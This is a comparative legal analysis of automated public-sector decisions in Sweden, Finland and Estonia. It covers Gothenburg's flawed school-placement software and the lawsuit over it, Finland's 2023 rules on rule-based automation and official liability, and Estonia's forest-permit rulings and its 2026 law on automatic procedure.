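Swedish law requires a municipality to place children in the school their parents choose, unless this would override another child's legitimate claim to a school near home. The Supreme Administrative Court (Högsta förvaltningsdomstolen) interpreted this rule in *HFD 2015 ref 50* (2015), a case from Lund. A boy lived 2.2 km from the school his parents wanted and 3.2 km from the alternative. Lund had given the places to the children who lived nearest, although some of them lived 650 metres from that school and only 900 metres from the other one. The court held that a municipality cannot override parents' wishes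 merely because other children live nearer, so a program that ranks children only by distance breaks the law.

Gothenburg also set its own distance limits. According to the city's statement *Nya beslut om skolplaceringar i grundskolan* (Göteborgs Stad, 2020), every child was entitled to a school within about 2 km up to year 3, 4 km in years 4 to 6, and 8 km in years 7 to 9. The city was supposed to measure these distances along walking or cycling routes, but the software measured them in a straight line. It also gave too little weight to parents' choices.

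A wide river runs through Gothenburg. About a hundred children from Majorna, on the south bank, got places at Lindholmen, which is close on the map but across the river. To get there they needed a tram, a bus and a boat.

### Two homes and two schools

Suppose Elsa lives on the south bank and Omar on the north bank. Each bank has a school with one free place, and each family has chosen the school on its own bank.

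| Child | School | Straight line | On foot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsa | South | 1.6 km | 1.9 km |
| Elsa | North | 0.8 km | 6.5 km |
| Omar | South | 1.5 km | 7.0 km |
| Omar | North | 1.0 km | 1.2 km |

A program that minimises total straight-line distance assigns Elsa to the north school and Omar to the south school, a total of 2.3 km. The placement both families asked for totals 2.6 km. On foot, the program's placement totals 13.5 km, compared with 3.1 km for the one the families wanted.

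Omar loses his place because the program treats Elsa as living 800 metres from his school. His parents can see that his journey is absurd, but not what caused it. The city would tell them by letter that another child had a stronger claim, which they could not check without knowing who the child was and where she lived.

With thousands of children, the chain gets longer. Omar may take the last place at the southern school from a girl who lives next door to it, and she then goes to another school. In an article for FEPS, a European policy foundation, Kronblad (2025) points out that a family's result might depend on a faulty decision five steps away.

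### How many children were affected

Estimates of the number of affected children range from 450 to over 1,000, partly because they cover different groups. In early summer 2020, the city offered to correct the placements of 450 children whose schools were more than 8 km away. Kronblad writes that about 700 children had to spend all their lower secondary years in the wrong school. The Stockholm School of Economics' *Tech seminar* (2022), an announcement of a seminar she gave, refers to more than 1,000 children who would have gone to other schools if the city had coded the system lawfully.

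The city's preliminary statistics make the highest figure plausible. The share of families who got none of their chosen schools rose from 4% in 2019 to 13% in 2020. About 10,700 families had made a choice, so roughly 960 more missed out than would have at the 2019 rate. The deterioration may have been worse than that, since parents could list five schools in 2020 and only three the year before. But a shortage of places in popular schools could explain some of the rise.

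### What individual appeals achieved

By 20 May 2020, about 875 families had appealed and about 2,500 had applied to change schools. Parents usually challenge such placements through a "legality review" in the administrative court. The court considers only the objections the parents raise, and it can annul the placement but not choose another school.

Two later Gothenburg judgments show how little court review can do about an error that affects many families. In Förvaltningsrätten i Göteborg's *Mål nr 3393-24* (2024), a single mother wanted her daughter to attend the same school as her older brother. The court annulled the daughter's placement because the city had ignored its own rule giving priority to siblings. It refused to consider the mother's request for a place at the brother's school, because the law does not let it replace the city's decision with its own. On the same day, in Förvaltningsrätten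 i Göteborg's *Mål nr 3602-24* (2024), it annulled another child's placement because the city had ignored the same rule.

In both cases the city had given first priority to children with few or no other schools nearby, which its rules did not allow. It had filled 25 places at the two schools this way. The judgments did not change those placements or help other families who had lost a place for the same reason but had not appealed.

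Leaving the 25 children's placements unchanged is defensible. In the Lund case, the national association of municipalities argued that a municipality should not have to move one pupil to make room for another. Gothenburg followed the same principle when it corrected its 2020 placements. It offered new places to about 70 children starting year 4, including some whose parents had not appealed, and promised that nobody would lose a place they wanted to keep.

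These offers reached more children than appeals alone would have, but the city made them only to children whose schools were beyond its own distance limits. If Elsa and Omar were starting year 7, their walks of 6.5 and 7 km would have been within the 8 km limit, so they would have had to apply to change schools. Göteborgs Stad's *Grundskoleförvaltningen är klar med ansökningar om skolbyten* reported that the city could not offer everyone a new place because many schools were full.

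Correcting placements by hand also created risks. An outside review, summarised in Göteborgs Stad's *Extern granskning av arbetet med skolval och skolplaceringar är klar* (2020), found that parents, managers and politicians had put improper pressure on officials. The officials had no case-management system, and the reviewers saw a risk that officials had changed decisions without objective grounds. None of the placements the reviewers sampled was wrong because of such pressure.

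In 2020 a government inquiry proposed abolishing appeals against school placements altogether. In its response, *Remissyttrande över betänkandet En mer likvärdig skola*, the Gothenburg administrative court (Förvaltningsrätten i Göteborg) agreed with the inquiry that the European Convention on Human Rights does not guarantee a place at a particular school. But it pointed out that pupils are entitled to a school reasonably near home, and that legality review had allowed them to enforce that right.

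### What the auditors found

In March 2021 the city's auditors issued their most serious grade of criticism against the school committee, according to Göteborgs Stad's *Stadsrevisionens granskning av verksamhetsåret 2020 avslutad* (2021). They still recommended discharging its members from liability.

Kronblad summarises their findings. The school authority had ignored warnings from headteachers and from the software's developers, who had told it that straight-line distances would give strange results. It had also entered wrong addresses for some schools. Staff were supposed to send a supervisor any decision that went against parents' wishes, but did not, so the person who formally made the decisions had never seen them.

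The authority made only a few spot checks before it published the placements, because it feared that administrators who saw individual results might be tempted to change them. The concern was reasonable, given the pressure that the outside reviewers later found. But staff could have counted how many children would have to cross the river, and this would not have required letting anyone change a placement.

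The reviews came too late for most of the children placed in 2020, but they probably helped children placed later. In its action plan, Göteborgs Stad's *Skolval 2020* (2020), the authority promised better planning of school capacity and rules that followed the Education Act more clearly. Göteborgs Stad's *Beslut om skolplacering i förskoleklass och grundskola* (2021) reported that 95% of families who had made a choice got one of their chosen schools the next spring, up from 87%.

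### The lawsuit

In May 2020, Kronblad asked the Gothenburg Administrative Court to find the code unlawful and invalidate the whole process, so that the city would have to place all the children again. She was not suing to get her son a different school. She argued that the software had made the decisions itself, which the law did not allow in municipalities until July 2022. She also objected to the straight-line distances and the treatment of parents' preferences.

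She had sent the city about 20 emails asking for the algorithm, but received neither the algorithm nor a formal refusal. She therefore used a statistical analysis of the placements to argue what rule must have produced them.

The city replied that officials had made the decisions with the software's support and that it had done its best to respect parents' wishes. According to Kronblad, it submitted no evidence for this. The city had access to the system and its settings, the addresses and choices entered into it, the developers' warnings and the staff who had handled the placements.

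The court held that, because the parties disagreed about the facts, Kronblad had to disprove the city's account by proving that software, not officials, had made the decisions. Her statistics were not enough. They could show a pattern of straight-line distances, but they could hardly show whether an official had looked at a placement before approving it. The court did not ask the city for the algorithm.

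The parents in Lund had won in the lower courts with similar evidence, a list of other children's addresses and distances. But Lund admitted which rule it had used and did not dispute the list.

The administrative court of appeal refused to hear Kronblad's case. She then took it to the Supreme Administrative Court and, while the case was pending, submitted the auditors' report, which supported her on all the main points. The court refused leave to appeal without giving reasons, and no court has ruled on whether the software was lawful.

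### Who should have to prove what

Kronblad argues that in cases about algorithms, the authority should have to prove that its system is lawful. The city could have shown how it measured distance far more easily than she could. Putting the whole burden of proof on the claimant also favors authorities that keep poor records and ignore requests over those that document their systems properly. Finland has since addressed part of this problem by requiring authorities to document automated procedures.

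Swedish courts can already shift the burden of proof to some extent. In its 2024 judgments, Förvaltningsrätten i Göteborg said that the claimant must normally prove a decision unlawful, but that the burden can pass to the municipality, which must be able to show the basis for its decision. The court cited a precedent from 2010, so this option was available when Kronblad sued. She had also raised the straight-line distances herself, so the rule that a court considers only the claimant's objections was no obstacle.

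Completely reversing the burden of proof would cause problems. Any resident of a Swedish municipality can request a legality review, even of a decision that does not affect them. One suspicious resident could then make a city defend all 12,000 placements, and a gap in its records might invalidate them shortly before the school year began. Most families had no reason to want that, as 78% of those who made a choice got their first choice. A small municipality that buys its software may also be unable to produce the code.

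A compromise would require the claimant to show a suspicious pattern first, and the authority then to explain it. EU discrimination law already works roughly like this. Kronblad would probably have met such a test, since four children from the same block had been placed in four different schools. A municipality that did not have the code could still explain which distances it had chosen and why.

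This would not settle what to do after the claimant wins. A court that can only annul decisions has no good way to correct a thousand placements without changing the other 11,000.

### What the code would have shown

Trelleborg, a municipality of about 40,000 people in southern Sweden, was the first in the country to fully automate decisions in its social services. When it refused to release the source code of its welfare system, the dispute went to court, which treated the code as a public document. Gothenburg never formally refused Kronblad's request, so she had no refusal to challenge in court.

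AlgorithmWatch's *Central authorities slow to react as Sweden’s cities embrace automation of welfare* reports that analysis of the code after the victory in Trelleborg brought little transparency, though it did reveal that the personal data of hundreds of people had wrongly become public. A right to the code also does not include a right to see the program run. In Högsta förvaltningsdomstolen's *HFD 2024 not. 35* (2024), a person asked an administrative court of appeal to show compiled programs on a screen. The court reasoned that it held only the readable source code and did not use the tools needed to compile it.

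In Gothenburg, the code would have shown how the program could measure distance and how it handled parents' choices, but it might not have shown which measure the city used. The developers had warned the authority against choosing straight-line distances, which suggests that the measure was a setting. The wrong school addresses were in the data, and only staff or approval records could show whether an official had reviewed a placement. The Dutch duty to disclose the choices, data and assumptions behind a decision, established in the AERIUS cases, would have been more useful to Kronblad than the code alone.

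Even with all of this, someone would have had to run the program again to identify the misplaced children, using walking distances, correct addresses and proper weight for parents' choices, and then compare the new placements with the original ones. The city could not give a parent the addresses and school choices of 12,000 children, but it could have made the comparison itself or let the auditors do it. Either would then have found Elsa and Omar, whether or not their parents had appealed.

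## Finland: a general law for rule-based decisions

In November 2019 Finland's deputy parliamentary ombudsman found that the tax administration's automated decisions, which numbered millions a year, were unlawful because parliament had never passed a law allowing them. Taxpayers had complained about errors in their assessments, but nobody had uncovered a failure on the scale of those in Denmark or Gothenburg.

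Finland's parliament passed a general law on automated administrative decisions in 2023. It lets agencies automate decisions only under rules that people have written in advance, which excludes AI models that learn from data. The government is now studying whether to relax that limit.

### Decisions without a legal basis

In Finland, which has no constitutional court, the Constitutional Law Committee checks bills before parliament passes them. Its members are members of parliament, who consult legal scholars. In 2018 and 2019 the committee examined four bills that would have let particular authorities, such as the immigration service, automate decisions, and found that none defined precisely enough which decisions software could make. According to Suomen hallitus' *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle julkisen hallinnon automaattista päätöksentekoa koskevaksi lainsäädännöksi* (2022), the government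 bill behind the present law, the committee then told ministers to stop proposing such rules sector by sector and to study what the general laws on administration needed.

The deputy ombudsman agreed with the committee and applied its reasoning to the tax administration, which had already automated widely without examining whether it needed legislation first. In April 2021 the Chancellor of Justice, who also supervises the legality of public authorities' actions, found that Kela, the social insurance institution, had no legal basis for its automated decisions either.

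Some of the errors that came to light were minor. In one case before the Chancellor, an employment office's software had issued a statement used for unemployment benefit claims, although the person was not an unemployed jobseeker and had no plans to claim. The error did no apparent harm.

The tax administration kept automating decisions after the ruling. At 14.5 million a year, it issued roughly 50 million before the new law took effect in May 2023. Most were presumably correct, since they applied clear rules to undisputed figures. Without the software, officials would have had to do about five million personal income tax assessments by hand. The main fault was the missing legal basis, which parliament could fix without tax bills having to be recalculated. Denmark, by contrast, had to stop its debt collection system, EFI, because it was taking money that people did not owe.

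### Who is responsible when no official decided

The Finnish constitution makes officials personally responsible for the lawfulness of their official acts. Anyone whose rights an official has unlawfully violated can demand the official's punishment and claim damages. This criminal liability applies only to individuals, so a victim cannot have an agency convicted instead.

When an official signs a tax decision, it is clear who acted. An automated decision comes from a system that many officials designed, tested and maintained. Before 2023, ministries and agencies had tried several ways of finding someone responsible, and none of them satisfied the reviewers:

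- One immigration bill made the agency's director general responsible. The Constitutional Law Committee called this artificial, because it was unclear which acts the director would actually answer for.
- An earlier version relied on the experts who set the software's rules. The committee found such indirect responsibility insufficient.
- The tax administration had "process owners", but its internal rules described their job so generally that the deputy ombudsman could not derive any precise liability from it.
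- Kela argued that its documentation always identified the responsible unit and employee. The Chancellor replied that the chain from that employee's act to a wrong decision could be too long and branching for anyone to be held liable.

The Finnish government proposed giving officials specific duties in building and supervising each system. An official who deliberately or negligently breaches such a duty can commit an offence, unless the breach is minor. This is a sensible way to apply the constitution to software, but it gives victims less than they might expect, because nobody has committed an offence if everyone documents, tests and monitors a program properly and it still treats a thousand people wrongly.

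Damages are easier to obtain, because an agency that failed to meet reasonable standards has to pay even if nobody can trace the error to a particular employee. But people who failed to appeal without good reason cannot recover a loss that an appeal would have prevented. That could be a problem with errors like EFI's, which debtors rarely noticed.

### What the 2023 amendments require

The Constitutional Law Committee gave its opinion on the new bill on 20 January 2023, according to Hirvonen (2023). Parliament approved two linked acts in February, and they took effect on 1 May.

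*Laki hallintolain muuttamisesta* (Suomen säädöskokoelma, 2023) amends the Administrative Procedure Act and determines which decisions agencies may automate. A case qualifies if nothing in it calls for individual judgement, or if an official has already assessed the parts that do. The software must follow rules written in advance and based on the law. In practice, an agency has to identify typical cases that it would always decide the same way. For example, it might decide in advance that income above a certain amount always meets a statutory condition.

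According to the bill, the requirement that decisions be rule-based excludes learning systems because they work with probabilities. Estonia's 2026 law, by contrast, is technology-neutral.

An agency cannot avoid these limits just by having an official sign each decision. According to the bill, a decision still counts as automated unless the official who approves it reviews its content with the care the law requires of any decision. An official who signs 200 proposals a day would probably fail this test, and if a language model had drafted the proposals, the agency would then be breaking the law.

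*Laki julkisen hallinnon tiedonhallinnasta annetun lain muuttamisesta* (Suomen säädöskokoelma, 2023) amends the Information Management Act and regulates how agencies build and run the software.

| Duty | What the agency must do |
|---|---|
| Documentation | Describe the rules clearly enough to prove that they are lawful, including how the system avoids discrimination, hears the person and gives reasons. Someone responsible for checking lawfulness must approve the document |
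| Testing | Verify before launch, and whenever it changes the system, that the system matches the document. The agency must name the person responsible |
| Monitoring | Check the quality of decisions and act without delay on errors that could affect them. Here too the agency must name the person responsible |
| Deployment decision | Decide formally to use the system, state the reasons and who decided, and publish the decision online |
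| Records | Be able to show for at least five years which rules decided a case and where a person took part |

These duties address several of the failures in Denmark and Sweden. EFI imposed payment plans without hearing debtors, and the government's lawyers had to run test cases to find out what it did. Before launching a system, a Finnish agency has to write down how it will hear people. In Gothenburg, Charlotta Kronblad lost her lawsuit because she could not prove that software had made the school placements. A Finnish agency would have to be able to show whether an official had taken part. The five-year period is also far longer than the six months for which the AI Act requires agencies to keep logs.

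The law does not require agencies to store the data used in each automated decision. The draft bill did, but the government dropped the requirement after consultation, reasoning that people already receive the grounds for the decision. Those grounds are enough for someone who spots a wrong figure in their own letter. But an auditor looking for everyone affected by the same mistake needs the data, which are available only if the agency kept them for another reason.

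### One application for a driving licence

Traficom, the transport and communications agency, was making about 100,000 automated decisions a year on driving licences before the law changed. Suppose Ville, an invented 18-year-old, applies for his first licence. With the licence conditions simplified, the law works like this:

1. Before Ville applies, Traficom's staff write the rules. The software is to grant a licence if the applicant is old enough, has passed the tests, is not banned from driving and reports no illness that affects driving. The person who checks lawfulness approves the document.
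2. Staff test the program against the document. The agency makes its deployment decision and publishes it.
3. Ville applies, and the software finds that he meets every condition and grants the licence. The decision must tell him that it was automated and where to find the deployment decision.
4. If Ville reports that he has epilepsy, an official reads the doctor's statement. The official can record an assessment and let the software finish the case, or decide it alone.
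5. If the software refuses Ville because of a driving ban that has expired, he can demand reconsideration free of charge. The law forbids software to decide such a request, so an official has to look at it.
6. If the official discovers that the program treats all expired bans as current, the agency must correct it without delay and document the error and its effects.

Individuals have this right to free reconsideration unless the decision gives them what they asked for and affects nobody else.

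The last step improves on the Swedish legality reviews, in which a court could annul one child's placement and leave the same error in others. One complaint from Ville can oblige Traficom to repair the program. But the new duty concerns the procedure, and other provisions determine whether and how an agency corrects past decisions. Another teenager whom the software refused for the same reason, but who never complained, has to rely on Traficom to investigate the error's effects thoroughly.

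### How agencies have used the law

So far the law seems mostly to have legalised and tidied up automation that already existed. Finnish Customs was already processing 91.5% of its 2.3 million decisions automatically in 2019. Agencies had 18 months to make older systems comply, and could meanwhile keep using them without offering free human reconsideration. Customs planned to adapt its older systems by the deadline of 31 October 2024. It also extended automation to new procedures, such as cancelling customs clearances for certain online purchases.

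Traficom says publicly that it does not use learning AI to make automated decisions and that an official handles any case that needs individual assessment. PRH, the patent and registration office, publishes its deployment decisions and distinguishes automated decisions from those that software drafts and an officer checks and finalises. The law also covers private bodies that perform public tasks. For example, the pension insurer Varma automates old-age pension decisions that it considers to need no individual judgement, according to its *Automated decision-making*.

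These pages help an applicant or a lawyer understand what a system is supposed to do, but they are weaker evidence of how well it works, because the law does not require agencies to publish their monitoring results. An agency could discover that 2% of its refusals were wrong, correct the program and document everything properly without telling the public.

During the consultation, the association of municipalities called the rules on responsibility excessive and argued that a lighter approach would satisfy the constitution. Kela objected to applying the rules to systems already in use. Other respondents found the provisions hard to understand. Small municipalities may well struggle to find separate people to approve, test and monitor a program, but they would also be harmed most by buying one that none of their staff understand.

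A larger gap is that the law covers only the decision that closes a case. An agency may use software, including a learning system, to gather information, draft a decision or choose which files officials examine, subject to other laws such as the ban on discrimination. The tax administration, for example, receives thousands of tips a year about possible tax evasion and already uses a machine learning model to identify low-risk ones that staff need not pursue, according to Sitra's *Datan ja tekoälyn hyödyntämisen esimerkkejä Suomesta* (2025). A wrongly discarded tip mostly benefits the person it concerned. But the 2023 rules would not apply to a model that picked people for investigation either, so they would have done little for the Dutch students whom DUO selected for home visits.

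The boundary between assisting and deciding is now under review. In September 2026 the newspaper Helsingin Sanomat reported that the small municipality of Humppila had given AI tasks that belonged to its administrative and technical directors. Demokraatti's *Tutkinta käyntiin* (2026) reported that deputy ombudsman Susanna Lindroos-Hovinheimo then opened an inquiry on her own initiative. She does not suspect misconduct, but wants to know which tasks the AI has and who is responsible for decisions made by a computer.

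### The study of AI in administrative procedure

Prime Minister Petteri Orpo's government promised in its programme to enable automated official decisions made with AI. In December 2025 the Ministry of Justice set up a preliminary study of what this would require (Oikeusministeriö, *Tekoälyn hyödyntäminen hallintomenettelyssä*, 2025). The study covers every stage from the opening of a case to the final decision, and examines when using AI before the decision would need new rules. It could therefore lead to changes that close the gap in the present law as well as relax the limit on learning systems.

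In March 2026 a specialist at the ministry wrote to the Estonian government to ask about its plans for automated decisions (Meritähti, 2026). The study's interim report, with examples of how agencies would use AI, is due by the end of December 2026, and the study runs until the end of 2027. After a public consultation, the ministry will consider separately whether to prepare a bill. Finland holds parliamentary elections in April 2027, so the next government will make that choice. Agencies are unlikely to be allowed to use learning systems for final decisions under the general law before 2028.

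Ministers are moving faster on tasks that do not end in a formal decision. Suomen hallitus (2026) proposed a law to promote the use of AI in official advice, intended to take effect on 1 January 2027 or as soon as possible afterwards. Agencies would have to check that the advice was lawful before launch and monitor it during use. Wrong advice can do as much damage as a wrong decision. If a chatbot wrongly tells a woman that she is not entitled to housing benefit, she may never apply, leaving her with no decision to challenge.

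Another draft bill would let the regional health authorities automate assessments of how urgently patients need care. Patients would keep the right to an assessment by a health professional. The council that reviews draft legislation wanted a closer analysis of how errors would affect patients' safety and legal protection, according to Demokraatti's *Lakineuvostolta kritiikkiä hoitotarpeen arvioinnin automatisoinnille* (2026).

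### Should learning systems be allowed to decide?

The best argument for the present limit is that an official can read a rule before it applies to anyone. A lawyer can check whether the rule follows the statute, and a tester can confirm that the program applies it. With a learning system, the agency can measure how often sampled results are right, but it is harder to guarantee that each decision is lawful or to say what the responsible official should have noticed.

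The limit has not prevented automation on a very large scale. Kela's software settles about 40 million pharmacy reimbursements a year, and a person handles the purchases it flags. Agencies have also not been pressing hard for change. The Ministry of Justice acknowledged that an earlier government project had not found widespread concrete demand from authorities for using AI in decisions. According to Demokraatti's *Tekoäly ei ole oikotie säästöihin* (2026), the think tank Demos Helsinki concluded in a report that AI had brought the public sector no quick savings and often created extra work.

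Some respondents to a 2020 consultation, however, found the exclusion of AI too restrictive and wanted a technology-neutral law. Fixed rules deal well with Ville's age and test results but cannot assess a doctor's letter, so the cases that take officials longest stay in the queue. A study published by EK (2024), the confederation of Finnish industries, argued that more automation and AI could save agencies considerable money because they handle so many cases. Canada's directive on automated decisions takes a middle way. It permits learning systems but sorts all systems into four levels of risk and requires a human to make the final decision at the higher levels.

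The wording of the Finnish law is also starting to look dated. It defines the rules as written in advance by a human, but programmers now routinely have AI write their code. AI-written code that only carries out an official's rule is presumably allowed. If a model drafts the rule and an official checks it line by line, the rule is as fixed and open to inspection as any other, but a literal reading of the law prohibits it. Parliament could allow such rules without also allowing systems whose reasoning nobody can inspect.

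Letting learning systems decide cases is harder to justify on present evidence, at least for refusals. A cautious first step would be to let them approve applications that affect only the applicant and leave every refusal to an official. Mistaken approvals would still cost public money, and agencies might later try to reclaim it, so this step would need a limit on recovery.

In October 2026 EK called for an amendment to the constitution's rule on officials' liability, as Demokraatti's *EK* (2026) reported. It wants managers and organisations to bear more of the responsibility, and considers the present restriction on AI completely unnecessary. Two successive parliaments must normally approve such an amendment, the second by a two-thirds majority. Amending that rule might not be enough, because the Ministry of Justice lists seven provisions of the constitution that its study must consider,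 including those on equality, privacy and good administration.

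## Estonia: forest permits and the 2026 law on automatic procedure

A permit to fell trees benefits the forest owner who applied for it but can harm neighbours. In Estonia, software approved felling within seconds without taking into account the rules that protect the green network, the natural areas and connecting corridors that planners mark out so that animals and plants can move between them. The Supreme Court ruled on this in September 2023 in case 3-21-979 (Päraküla).

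Estonia had no general law on automated decisions at the time. Its parliament, the Riigikogu, passed one in June 2026, on the same day it sharply raised the cost of taking an agency to court.

### What the software left out

Estonian forest owners notify the Environmental Board before they fell trees, and the Board registers the notification if the felling is lawful. A computer can do much of this check because the state's forest register holds data such as the species and age of the trees on each plot.

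Suppose a forest owner wants to clear three hectares of mature spruce in a wooded corridor between two bogs. Under the municipality's plan, felling must not stop animals from using the corridor. The software approves the felling because the trees are old enough and the area is small enough. An official who read the plan might have asked how wide the corridor is at that point, what the neighbours felled last winter, and whether the owner could leave a strip of trees standing.

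The Supreme Court held that an automated decision is an ordinary administrative decision. The Administrative Procedure Act therefore applies, including the duties to establish the facts and give reasons. Where the agency has discretion, its reasons must include the considerations it relied on. If the program has no step for assessing the corridor, the Board has no considerations on that point to give, and the Board cannot justify the omission by explaining how the program works.

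This is more useful to someone who has received a wrong decision than the Finnish deputy ombudsman's objection about the missing legal basis, because it lets them challenge an automated decision on the same grounds as any other.

The court also held that an official must deal with atypical cases. For the green network, the Board can arrange this fairly easily by checking each notification against the planners' map and sending every match to an official. If the network covers most of a district's forest, this will end most of the automation there, which may be the right result. Cases that are atypical because of something no register contains, such as a spring on Jaan's plot that supplies the next farm, are much harder to identify. The software will treat his notification as routine unless somebody tells the Board about the spring.

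Felling also leaves little time for a correction, because a court that annuls Jaan's permit cannot restore the trees. A neighbour who wants to save them has to learn of the permit, go to court and obtain a temporary order before Jaan's contractor arrives. When the Board takes a few weeks over a notification, the neighbour also has those weeks to act. A decision within seconds removes that time, so the safeguard has to come before the approval, or the Board has to delay when the approval takes effect.

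Felling permits show why Finland keeps free human reconsideration for approvals that affect people other than the applicant. An agency that sends only refusals to an official would have issued all of these permits without human review.

### A form that would not accept an application

The Tammer case concerned an earlier stage, before the agency had made a decision. Ivo Pilving, who heads the Supreme Court's administrative law chamber, discussed it alongside Päraküla in a talk in Kyiv. Tammer had to apply through the police's online portal by a deadline, in a matter connected with weapons permits. The application needed a psychiatrist's certificate, which Tammer could not get in time because of long waiting lists. The portal did not accept incomplete applications, so the application was late.

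Section 15 of the Administrative Procedure Act requires an agency to accept an incomplete application and set a deadline for supplying what is missing. An official at a counter would have taken Tammer's papers and asked for the certificate later. The portal's designers had made the certificate a mandatory field, so the portal would not accept the incomplete application as the Act required.

The Supreme Court excused the late application, but the majority did not find the portal's design unlawful. A dissenting opinion concluded that portals should accept incomplete applications and help people correct them.

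The majority's view is defensible if applicants can apply another way, such as by emailing the papers, and know that they can. But most people who meet a blocked form will probably assume that the law requires the missing document that day, and the dissent deals better with their situation. The judgment helped Tammer but does not oblige the police to change the form.

This kind of error is also hard to count. A refused application usually leaves a file and a letter, but when a form stops someone from pressing "send", the agency may have no record of the attempt. Its statistics will include only complete applications submitted on time. The error is easier to fix, by adding a button that lets people submit the form anyway and state what is missing.

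### Five years of drafts

The Ministry of Justice drafted rules on automated decisions in 2021. The resulting bill, 634 SE, lapsed when parliament's term ended in 2023. The Supreme Court decided Päraküla that autumn, so Estonian agencies had a leading judgment on automation almost three years before they had a statute.

According to the Riigikogu, agencies were already using automated procedures in several fields without an explicit framework that set limits. One example is the annual motor vehicle tax.

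The ministry, by then the Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs, tried again with a draft that became bill 866 SE. The law faculty in Tartu responded late, on 6 February 2026, because the consultation fell during its end-of-year exams. The faculty wrote in Tartu Ülikool's *Arvamus eelnõule “Haldusmenetluse seaduse ja avaliku teabe seaduse muutmise seadus”* (2026) that the draft would significantly affect fundamental rights and that the ministry had paid too little attention to these effects in its explanatory memorandum. It also objected that the draft did not distinguish between types of decision, between wide and narrow discretion, or between rules with and without undefined legal concepts.

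The faculty's argument had some merit, because a single clause permitting automation treats a car tax bill and an order to remove a child from home alike, as both are administrative decisions. The bill that reached the Riigikogu's constitutional committee, however, distinguished between some kinds of rule, and the committee then had to decide where to draw the line between them.

### Discretion and undefined concepts part ways

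The new rules are in § 7¹ of the Administrative Procedure Act. As the bill stood at the start of June, the second subsection restricted automation where the law gave the agency discretion or contained an undefined legal concept. In those cases, the agency could automate a decision only if a special act, meaning a law on that particular field, allowed it.

On 4 June the ministry asked the committee to drop the second restriction. According to the minutes (Riigikogu 2026), Illimar Pärnamägi, who heads the ministry's public law division, said that undefined concepts are by nature open to interpretation, and that their mere presence in a statute could prevent automation even where it was possible. The ministry considered a restriction for discretion enough.

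Isamaa, a conservative opposition party, proposed the opposite in an amendment that would have ruled out automatic procedure for exercising discretion and for interpreting undefined concepts. The amendment contained no reference to special acts. The three versions compare as follows.

| What the law on the matter contains | Bill before the amendment | Isamaa's proposal | Committee's version |
|---|---|---|---|
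| Fixed conditions only | Software may decide | Software may decide | Software may decide |
| An undefined legal concept | Only if a special act allows it | No automation | Software may decide |
| Discretion | Only if a special act allows it | No automation | Only if a special act allows it |

The committee's chairman, Ando Kiviberg, asked whether the ministry's text solved the same problem as Isamaa's amendment. Pärnamägi replied that it did, in a less restrictive way. That answer is hard to accept for undefined concepts, because Isamaa wanted to bar software from handling them and the ministry wanted to allow it. The committee adopted the ministry's wording by six votes to none, with Priit Sibul of Isamaa abstaining. Sibul then cast the only vote for his party's amendment.

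Still, the ministry was right that the earlier restriction was crude. Suppose a law grants an allowance to parents of a "dependent child". In nearly every claim, the child is young and lives with the parent, so the phrase needs no interpretation. The earlier restriction would have barred software from deciding any of these claims because the phrase is difficult to apply in perhaps one claim in a hundred.

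There is also a legal argument for treating undefined concepts and discretion differently. A court can correct an agency's reading of an undefined concept, but it will not choose the outcome for the agency where the agency has discretion. A misread concept is therefore easier to put right, provided the person affected goes to court.

But the line between discretionary and non-discretionary decisions can depend on a single word. If a law says an agency "may" extend a deadline when the applicant has a good reason, the agency has discretion, so software can make the decision only if a special act allows it. If parliament then changes "may" to "must", that restriction disappears, even though the difficult part of the decision, judging whether the applicant's reason is a good one, is the same.

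Jaan's corridor raises the same problem. A plan's ban on felling that stops animals from using a corridor contains an undefined concept. If the law obliges the Board to approve every felling that meets the conditions, the Board has no discretion, and the committee's version requires no special act before software may approve Jaan's notification. The Supreme Court's holding that an official must deal with atypical cases is an obstacle to such automatic approval.

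Finland's test is better because it depends on whether the individual case calls for judgement, not on the words of the statute. Under an Estonian version, software would have paid the allowance for the six-year-old and sent the disputed claim to an official. Estonian courts can reach much the same result through Päraküla, but an agency that commissions software is more likely to follow a condition if it is written into § 7¹ than if the agency has to infer it from a ruling about forests.

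Requiring a special act makes ministers defend each use of software in public before it begins, and members of parliament can ask what the program would do with a case like Jaan's, but this safeguard works only if they ask. Riigikogu's *Protokoll nr 110* (2026) records that members passed the general law on 17 June by 46 votes to 7, with two abstentions. It was item 18 of 30 in a sitting that ended at eleven minutes past midnight. The parliament's own account of the day, in which it passed 28 acts, lists speakers on many of the bills but none on this one.

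### The right to reach a person

In the version before the committee, the third subsection of § 7¹ gave people a right to personal contact with someone acting for the agency and a right to be heard, and it required the agency to inform them of these rights.

That text gave the rights to a participant in the procedure "or" the applicant. After a language editor queried the word, the committee replaced it with "and" without a vote, so that both have the right to be heard and both must be told of that right. In a felling case, this change could matter more than anything else in the subsection. Jaan is the applicant, while a neighbour whose rights the felling may affect can be a participant. Under the old wording, the Board could have argued that it only had to inform Jaan.

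Jaan hardly needs a hearing, since he gets what he wants, but the neighbour does, and a hearing held after the approval is of little use. An agency cannot invite a neighbour's comments and also decide within seconds, so it must either find out in advance whether a case affects other people or slow down every decision.

A right to contact the agency does not guarantee human review. The agency complies with the wording of the rule even if the caller only reaches a helpdesk worker who can read the decision aloud but cannot reopen the file.

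The act also requires agencies to tell people how the automated procedure works. According to the Riigikogu, the purpose is that a person should know why the agency made the decision and how they can challenge it. An agency can easily explain the procedure without explaining a particular decision. For example, the Board might state on its website that the software compares each notification with the forest register. Any careful reader could then notice that the green network was missing, which is valuable to know because it concerns every permit. But the neighbour would still not know which figures the software had used for Jaan's plot unless the decision itself gave reasons.

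### What the Supreme Court wanted added

In its opinion to parliament on the bill, the Supreme Court objected that the bill did not require regular audits of the algorithms, and it doubted that the rules were adequate for AI agents. The committee accepted the court's request for a clearer rule on electronic seals, and it spent more of the meeting on seals than on discretion. None of the four amendments before it that day would have introduced audits.

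A regular audit would have suited the forest permits well. An auditor could have compared a year's approvals with the map of the green network and listed every felling inside the network, without needing access to the source code or a complaint from a neighbour.

Audits cost money, and requiring one every year would be excessive for a small agency whose only program adds up fees. Parliament could have tied the interval between audits to the harm a wrong decision can do, with frequent audits for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as felling permits.

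The lack of an audit duty matters more in Estonia than it would in Finland because the Estonian law is technology-neutral. A program that applies a written rule gives the same answer until someone changes the rule or the data, so testing it before launch is reasonable. That is not enough for a language model, which may answer differently after its supplier updates it, even if the agency has changed nothing.

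AI agents fit the law even less well. The law's restriction on discretion assumes that someone can say in advance what the software will decide and on which legal basis. An agency may not know beforehand which steps an AI agent will take to reach a decision, and each step can affect someone's rights.

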